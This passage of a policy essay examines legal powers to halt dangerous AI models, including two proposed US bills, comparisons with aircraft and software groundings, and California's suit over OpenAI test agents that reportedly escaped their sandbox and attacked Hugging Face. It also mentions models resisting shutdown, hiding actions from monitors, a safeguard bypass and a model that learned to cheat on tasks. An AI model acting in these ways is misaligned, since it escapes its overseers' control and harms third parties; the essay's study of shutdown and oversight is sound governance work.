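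Homeland Security would act through CISA, which ordered federal departments to disconnect SolarWinds' Orion software in 2020 but could not give orders to SolarWinds itself. This bill would let CISA give orders to AI companies, and those orders would protect the public as well as the government.

#### Only after an incident

The department could order a company to act only after determining that an incident "has occurred". The bill recognises four kinds:

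- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

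Only the third kind requires someone to be hurt. The bill therefore allows early action on a system that is slipping out of control. The department could step in after an agent concealed a single action from its monitor, though its order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

It is much weaker against misuse. If people found a way to make a chatbot explain how to produce a nerve agent, the chatbot would not be resisting shutdown or pursuing its own goal, so the department might be unable to act until people had died. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would probably not have qualified as an incident either. The FRONTIER Act is better suited to misuse because it allows an order based on a risk.

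After receiving an order, the company would have to tell users as far as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would have to verify this through an audit, an inspection or technical data. Perez faulted the EU's AI Act for not requiring anyone to confirm that a system has stopped, which this bill would require. Preserving the weights would keep the evidence and allow the product to be restored.

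A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, and five days without a reply would count as a refusal. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, without the six-week wait that Larkspur faced. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

However, the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for returning to service, and it doesn't require the department to set any. A company whose model had been off for a year would have to rely on an appeal it had probably lost or on the department's goodwill. Congress has not passed this bill either. If it takes the bill up, it would do well to borrow the FRONTIER Act's rules on lifting an order.

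### Asking a judge first, and a British amendment

Both bills let an official stop a model and defend the decision afterwards. Congress could instead require the government to prove to a court that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it.

Under such a law, Commerce could not have shut down Fable 5 with only a letter. Officials would have had to show a judge their evidence, which they still have not published. But Larkspur's model would have kept helping people attack water plants until a judge ruled. Courts can issue temporary orders within a day or so in an emergency, but the government would have to assemble its proof first. A judge might well have found the FAA's early evidence against the 737 MAX too weak to show that a catastrophe was imminent.

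Anthropic's experience in June is still a fair argument for involving a judge early. If a provisional order lapsed after a week without court confirmation, the FRONTIER Act would keep most of its speed and its worst gap would be shorter.

A proposed amendment in Britain concerns data centres, where hosted models run. Power over data centres could help a government act against a foreign developer that ignored its orders but rented computers in the country. It would do little about a model running in Virginia, which people in Britain could still use over the internet. Switching off a whole data centre would also interrupt every other customer's work, so an order would need to specify the computers running the dangerous model. Like the hosts of open-weight models, the operator might not know which ones those were.

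### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first big test of American law after the Fable 5 order involved models that the public was not using. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models got onto the internet and broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download (City & State PA, 2026).

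The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges a coordinated attack by hundreds of AI agents that lasted about two and a half days. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) gives further figures from the complaint: around 1,200 agents took part in a message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, taking roughly 17,600 hostile actions.

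OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later. If so, no shutdown law could have stopped the attack while it was happening, because the only company able to carry out a shutdown order did not know one was needed. Knight Capital's staff, by contrast, knew within minutes that something was wrong. An off switch for agents therefore needs a monitor that detects when they leave the environment they are supposed to stay in.

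The two bills would treat this incident very differently. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were in a test when they escaped. The department could argue that the test ended when the agents reached the internet, since the bill describes red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill does not set that condition for other structured testing, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that no incident had occurred. Lieu's bill may therefore not cover one of the clearest cases of lost control so far. A short amendment could fix this by ending the exception as soon as a system affects anything outside the test.

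The FRONTIER Act has no exception for testing, and its orders can cover development and internal use. The agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, and the act's definition includes both. Commerce would still have to show a material risk that something similar would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face does not seem to have come close to causing that much harm, but the secretary could point to what the same agents might have done in a hospital's network.

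### What California wants a judge to order

Fifteen states responded within weeks, demanding an explanation from OpenAI on 3 August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November.

Bonta relied on two general laws. The state's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or misleading business practices, and he alleges that OpenAI falsely told the public it tested its models under strict control. Public nuisance law lets officials act against something that harms the community at large, such as a polluting factory. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's way of developing and testing models is a public nuisance because it endangers any computer connected to the internet.

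The California Attorney General's Office also alleges that OpenAI's agents got into a foreign government's database of health information and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems. It says OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's claim that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. No court has yet tested these allegations.

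Bonta asks for an injunction ordering OpenAI to change its conduct and for abatement, which would require it to remove the nuisance. He also wants OpenAI to give up money it gained through the alleged violations. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that he seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation.

The penalties could be trivial or substantial, depending on how the court counts violations. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted each of the 17,600 hostile actions that way, they would total $88 million. The FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty would pass $88 million on the ninth day of disobedience.

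The injunction matters more. Since the complaint is about development and testing, a judge who sided with California would be more likely to restrict those than to take ChatGPT away from its users. The court might bar OpenAI from testing models for hacking ability until it had a secure environment and continuous monitoring. Such an order would stop an activity inside the company, which the EU's power to recall a model from the market was not designed to do.

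According to Headwaters Wire's account of the complaint, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September, and the pause ended on 1 October. That pause was voluntary, like Uber's in 2018. Under an injunction, OpenAI would have to satisfy a judge before it could resume whatever the judge had stopped.

Bonta sued under two existing laws that do not single out AI developers, so his suit could probably go ahead even if the FRONTIER Act became law. The bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on AI developers for safety disclosures, audits and incident reports, but it would let them enforce general laws like these. OpenAI could still argue that an injunction requiring outside audits amounted to a forbidden state rule.

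But a lawsuit is a slow way to stop something dangerous. Bonta filed four months after the attack, and no ruling had been reported by early December. He could ask for a temporary injunction before trial, but he would need strong evidence, which he says OpenAI is withholding. The company has answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", according to the complaint. Unlike California's DMV in its dispute with Cruise, Bonta has no permit to suspend, so he has to ask the court to make OpenAI cooperate.

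If he wins, the judge will have to turn "adequate safeguards" into terms that someone can check. The judge could follow the Multidata decree and have an outside expert inspect OpenAI's test environment and certify it to the court. OpenAI could then resume each kind of test as the expert approved it. In Multidata's case, that arrangement came more than two years after the hospital in Panama found the error. By comparison, OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 between June and November.

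## What the cases share, and what would make an AI product possible to ground

The table sets the main cases side by side. "Order to halt" is the time the addressee took, or had, to stop the product.

| Case and authority | Trigger | Addressee | What stopped | Order to halt | Duration | Terms of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019: FAA | Two crashes with a possible shared cause | Airlines | Passenger flights | At once, except aircraft in the air | 20 months | New software, rewiring, pilot training |
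| Airbus A320, 2025: EASA and FAA | One aircraft pitched down by itself | Airlines | Aircraft with one software version | Before the next flight | Hours, or longer for new hardware | A version without the fault |
| Cruise, 2023: California DMV | A car dragged a pedestrian | Cruise | Driverless cars in California | At once | Over 13 months, until Cruise's owner gave up | Satisfy the DMV; no test specified |
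| Waymo, 2026: California DMV | Cars kept entering construction zones | Waymo | Driverless freeway trips in California | Probably at once | No end reported by early December | Evidence that the cars handle such situations |
| Multidata, 2003: US court, for the FDA | Years of failed inspections | The maker | Production and sale | Hospitals' copies kept running | 13 years, until the maker closed | An expert's certificate and FDA consent |
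| SolarWinds Orion, 2020: CISA | Hackers' code in updates | Federal civilian agencies | Orion on their networks | Under a day | From 5 days, depending on version and network | Update or rebuild |
| Kotak Mahindra Bank, 2024: Reserve Bank of India | Weak systems and outages | The bank | New online customers and credit cards | At once | Almost 10 months | Outside audit and repairs |
| Smittestopp, 2020: Datatilsynet | Tracking out of proportion to its benefit | Public health institute | The whole app | 4 days after notice of a ban | Permanent | None; a new app replaced it |
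| ChatGPT, 2023: Garante | Unlawful data use, no age check | OpenAI | The service in Italy | About 2 days | 4 weeks | Seven measures |
| DeepSeek, 2025: Garante | Inadequate answers about data | Two companies behind the chatbot | Website reportedly stayed open | No confirmed halt | Unclear | None agreed |
| Grok, 2026: Indonesia | Sexual images made from real photographs | Access to the service, whatever xAI did | The service in Indonesia | Same day | About 3 weeks | Promised safeguards |
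| Kaspersky, 2024: US Commerce Department | Russian power over the maker | Kaspersky and resellers | Sales, then updates | 1 month for sales, 3 for updates | No end date | None |
| TikTok, 2025: US Congress | Chinese control | App stores and hosts | The service in the United States | 270 days | Under a day | Sale of the US business |
| Tornado Cash, 2022: US Treasury | Money laundering | Americans | Much of its use, but not the code | No halt | 2 years 7 months on the sanctions list | None |
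| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026: US Commerce Department | A safeguard bypass | Anthropic | Both models, worldwide | Under 5 hours | 2 weeks for Mythos 5, 18 days for Fable 5 | Negotiated |

The officials who acted against a chatbot or an AI model all relied on data protection law, content rules or export controls, none of which was written for dangerous AI. This limited what they could demand. The Garante could make OpenAI post notices, and Lutnick could require a licence for Fable 5, but neither law set a safety standard for a model to meet. Regulators outside AI borrow laws less often. The FAA, the FDA, California's DMV and CISA all had powers meant for roughly the danger they faced.

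Among the programs, those hosted on their makers' computers stopped fastest, except for DeepSeek, whose maker denied that European law applied. Orion was installed on machines across the government, but CISA could still demand a halt within a day because the law obliged the people running those machines to obey. Speed therefore depends on authority over whoever can turn the program off, and hosting helps mainly by reducing the number of places where it must be turned off. Automatic cutoffs have played a small part so far, accounting for 32 of the 241 halts in Perez's incident data, fewer than any other kind.

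Few orders stated at the outset, in terms that someone could check, what would end the stop. The A320 directive, the Multidata decree, the Kotak order and the TikTok law did. OpenAI waited 12 days to be told what would end its stop, and Boeing waited 17 months for a draft of its terms.

### A law that fits software, and a register

An airworthiness directive works because nobody may fly without a certificate. A law on AI has to forbid some other activity, such as offering a model to the public, running it or developing it. The EU's power to recall a model applies to the EU market, so it probably doesn't cover a model that a laboratory uses only internally. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, lets agencies demand that a system stop temporarily after a serious incident. Perez considers the law's division of duties the most complete of any national law he examined. In South Korea, the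 head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life. This is a strong legal power, but nobody knows which agency would use it.

A law that covered only developers would be too narrow for AI agents. Perez lists six places where someone can halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips, and the electricity supply. The developer typically controls only the model and the servers it runs on. Perez proposes an emergency power, limited to cases of serious and imminent harm, over the cloud companies and other firms that supply the rest.

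An order also has to identify its target. EASA could list the forbidden A320 computers by part number. The EU keeps a public database of high-risk AI systems and New York will publish a list of large developers, but an official couldn't use either to find out which companies are running a given version of a model. A useful register would list each version, its safeguards, the firms that host it and the products built on it. It would need to include the safeguards because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, so an entry listing only the weights could not have distinguished them. A digital fingerprint of the weights would help honest hosts comply by identifying exact copies, but it would do little against evasive hosts because altering a single number changes the fingerprint.

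### Evidence good enough to act on

California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require it within 72 hours from 2027. Both laws shorten the limit to 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. But Perez points out that neither law specifies what the receiving agency should do with the report or authorizes anyone to interrupt the model. The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would combine a 15-day reporting deadline with a power to act. Fifteen days is slow for an emergency, given that the FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash.

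A developer's own reports are a weak basis for an order because the developer wants to keep its product on sale. Hospitals and banks may notice a fault earlier, but under the EU's AI Act they must report a serious incident to the provider first and the authority afterwards. Perez proposes that they tell both at once, and that credible evidence from them trigger an official evaluation with a deadline. Both changes seem a small burden compared with the delay they would prevent.

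Outside testers could have narrowed the dispute over Fable 5 if they had already known the model well. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside the laboratories, with the same access as employees and a right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this, but the arrangement depends on contracts and no law requires it. An authority that relied on these evaluators would need a right of access that a company could not withdraw.

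Testers and investigators also need records. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customers' Fable data so it can study bypasses, much as California makes driverless-car companies keep sensor data from before a crash. Developers of AI agents have to store such records where the agents cannot change them.

### Someone who can stop it, in stages

Under the EU's AI Act, a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system or sells it under its own name takes over the provider's duties, including the duty to fix the system. The company that trained the model may still be running it, but for that system it owes the new provider only information and technical help. An official could therefore send an order to a firm that cannot switch the system off.

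Voluntary cooperation is less reliable than a clear duty to help. When the Conficker worm began spreading in 2008, antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers worked together to contain it. According to Perez, one participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". He therefore wants a plan, agreed before a system goes into use, that binds every firm whose help would be needed to stop it. The plan should include a way to verify shutdown orders, because an attacker who could forge one could take down a hospital's software.

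A company that can shut down an AI model also needs ways to restrict it without shutting it down. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), by O'Brien and colleagues, is the starting point for research on withdrawing a model in stages. A developer can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, disable a capability, forbid a type of use or shut the model down. Customers come to depend on a model, so a company that can only shut everything off will hesitate to act on an early warning. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend an allowlist of known users who can keep access when everyone else loses it. Commerce's list of approved users for Mythos 5 worked in a similar way.

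*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes how to choose among these steps as an open technical problem. In the earlier cases, the pilots' checklist for the 737 MAX, the temporary protections for Ivanti's products and Waymo's first repair all failed. Developers should therefore test each restriction before an emergency, just as European trading firms must test their cancellation switches every year. They should also agree with the regulator on what evidence would require moving from a partial restriction to a full shutdown.

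### Checking that the model is off

Officials cannot tell from a failed login whether a company's own staff are still running a model, so they need to see inside the data centre. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the available methods by how ready they are. It identifies no technological hurdle to monitoring or restricting AI at the data-centre level, but reports that controls built into the chips had no working prototypes.

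Some researchers want chips that keep running only while a manufacturer or regulator renews their permission. A company that ignored an order would lose its computing power when the permission ran out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that such a control would be "a government-mandated security vulnerability" in every advanced AI chip and could push AI use into an underground market. The objection is convincing for hosted frontier models, because only a few companies run them and inspectors could visit those companies without making everyone's chips less secure.

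### Stopping without a second accident

A badly planned stop can cause a disaster. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train overnight on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec and applied too few hand brakes. A fire broke out in the locomotive, and firefighters shut off the engine, as railway instructions directed. This cut the air supply to the brakes, and the train rolled into the town, killing 47 people. Canadian and American regulators responded with rules on how to secure stopped trains.

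Perez argues that AI law needs similar rules. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", but it does not define a safe state. If someone shuts off an AI agent while it is moving a hospital's records between two databases, for example, some records may end up in neither.

Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service during an interruption, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies. He would also delay some irreversible actions so that people have time to intervene, for example by holding a bank transfer before it becomes final.

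Businesses can prepare for a shutdown without waiting for a law. *The Off Switch*, by the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, advises them to list the tasks that depend on a particular model and confirm that a comparable one could take over. In June, Anthropic's customers could fall back on Opus 4.8. If Lutnick had named every Claude model, they would have needed a contract with another company.

### A standard for coming back

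When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, Bove reports. Nobody could test a model against that standard. The test of the new classifier was more useful but covered only Amazon's technique.

A good standard must allow some failures, because requiring perfect safeguards would keep every current model off the market. An order could set a maximum failure rate, measured on the original bypass and on variations of it. It could also limit how many harmless requests the repaired model may refuse, since a model that refuses everything would pass any safety test. The order should name who runs the test and who decides. Perez adds that an emergency order should expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that it is necessary.

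### What an order could do in a day

If an authority had all of this in place and ordered a dangerous model stopped, how much it could achieve within a day would depend on how the model reaches its users.

#### A model served only by its developer

The developer could cut off every user within hours, as Anthropic did in June. If it had prepared smaller steps, it could instead suspend certain accounts, disable a tool or keep only approved hospitals and security teams online. Inspectors could reach the data centre the same day if they already knew where the model ran.

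The order would not undo what the model had already done, and a customer could keep an agent running by connecting its program to another company's model. This supports an argument in CyberScoop that kill switches will not be a simple fix for unpredictable agents. Repairs would also take longer than a day, as they did in June.

#### A model resold through several clouds

The developer may not be able to shut down its model everywhere on its own. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the companies through which businesses can use the model. On Google's cloud, Anthropic manages one version of the service and Google manages another. Stopping the second version could therefore require Google's cooperation, so an order should name the cloud providers as well as the developer.

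If everyone cooperated, the main services could be off within a day. In June, an order addressed to Anthropic alone was enough. If a developer refused, an authority could turn to the cloud companies, as Congress did with TikTok's hosts. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes research in which cloud companies keep records, verify customers and enforce rules, and notes that the companies supplying computers for training also run finished models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates cutting off a customer as feasible now, because cloud companies already suspend accounts that break their rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a stricter system in which only verified customers could obtain the computing power to train a frontier model.

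Much of this research concerns training, which uses a lot of computing power in one place. Running a model for a few customers takes far less, so a cloud company could more easily miss it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) points out that the approach also depends on cloud companies' cooperation. Customers can also move to a provider in another country.

A day would probably not be enough to trace every product built on the model. A clinic might use a translation service that rents the model from a reseller, and the developer and the cloud company might not know about the clinic. Its patients could lose the service without warning. Restoring access could also be slower than cutting it off, as it was for Fable 5, because each cloud company has to bring the model back.

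#### A model used only inside the laboratory

A company could stop using an internal model immediately without taking down any public service, but an authority might have no power to order it to stop. Of the two American bills, only the FRONTIER Act would apply to a model the company had never released.

The bigger problem is that outsiders may not know the model exists, let alone whether it has stopped. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed its own work twice earlier that year without announcing it at the time. In February it undid part of a model's training after finding that the model had learned to cheat on its tasks, and in April it froze some of its training environments. A company could also keep working on a model after being ordered to stop, without anyone outside noticing.

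An order could restrict an internal model instead of stopping it. OpenAI set such limits voluntarily in August, when it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and moved the model to isolated test environments, while development continued. An authority could require similar limits within a day if it had inspectors or evaluators in the building. Without them, it would have to rely on what the company told it. If an agent or a thief had already copied the weights to another computer, stopping the laboratory's copy would not be enough.

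#### A model with downloadable weights

Within a day, an authority could act against the developer's own service, the main download sites and the large cloud companies. That would stop many casual users and most law-abiding businesses.

A regulator could not recall the copies of a model that people had already downloaded. Barnett and colleagues found no technological obstacle to restricting the release of dangerous models, but the methods that might keep control after release are far from ready. They gave their lowest rating to two of these methods, making models that run only on particular hardware and making models that nobody can retrain for dangerous uses. *Beyond Training* cites an argument that highly capable open-weight models make control through cloud companies partly obsolete, because people can run them in many places.

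The best time to stop an open model is therefore before its release, when one company still holds all the copies. A regulator would have to test the model then. The standard of proof for stopping it should arguably be lower than for a hosted model, because officials can lift a mistaken delay a month later but cannot reverse a release. The same reasoning could justify delaying every open model indefinitely, so any delay would need a fixed time limit.

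### The objections to having the power

Officials might use a shutdown power to punish companies they dislike, and the June order gave critics reason to worry about this. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a dispute with Anthropic, welcomed the order and wrote of the company's expulsion from the Pentagon that "every passing day proves why that was the right move." This does not prove that the dispute caused the order, but such a suspicion is hard to dispel when the law has no published standard.

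Supporters of a new law can reply that the government has already stopped two models without one. A statute that required written reasons, applied the same test to every company and gave a court an early role would make abuse harder. The reply is convincing only if officials can no longer use export law to avoid the statute's conditions.

Shutdowns can also hurt the people they are meant to protect, because security teams lose a tool for finding flaws and other users lose services they rely on. The damage may outlast the order, since businesses that leave do not return as soon as it ends. After a judge blocked the Interior Department's drilling halt in 2010, the department issued another with the same effect. Perez recounts that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, the number of deepwater permits fell by about 71 percent, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The oil spill itself may explain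 part of this damage.

The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further and argues that the switch would cause the disaster it is supposed to prevent. A switch that criminals or a hostile state could trigger would be dangerous, especially once hospitals and power companies depend on the same few models. But AI companies can already turn off their hosted models, so the sensible response is to protect those controls, verify each order and keep essential services able to run without the model. Allowlists would reduce the harm to defenders, though small security teams left off the list by oversight would still lose access.

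Customers may also move to models that no government can switch off. After the June order, the consultancy Constellation Research suggested in *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies might need open models they can own, or might do better to avoid the newest models. It also expected American developers to become more cautious and lose ground to Chinese ones. Part of this risk comes from the way Commerce acted. Companies can plan more easily for a power with known triggers, notice where possible and a way to return to service than for a letter that arrives on a Friday afternoon. Some foreign customers would leave anyway, because they object to any American official being able to cut them off.

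How much their departure matters depends on the reason for the order. If officials stop a model for an ability that a free model also offers, attackers will switch to the free one. If the stopped model is well ahead of the others, the order delays attackers until the others catch up. But if the model has a fault of its own, such as giving patients the wrong dose or deleting customers' files, stopping it protects its users even when other models remain available. Likewise, it made sense for airlines to replace the A320's faulty software whether or not other aircraft had it.
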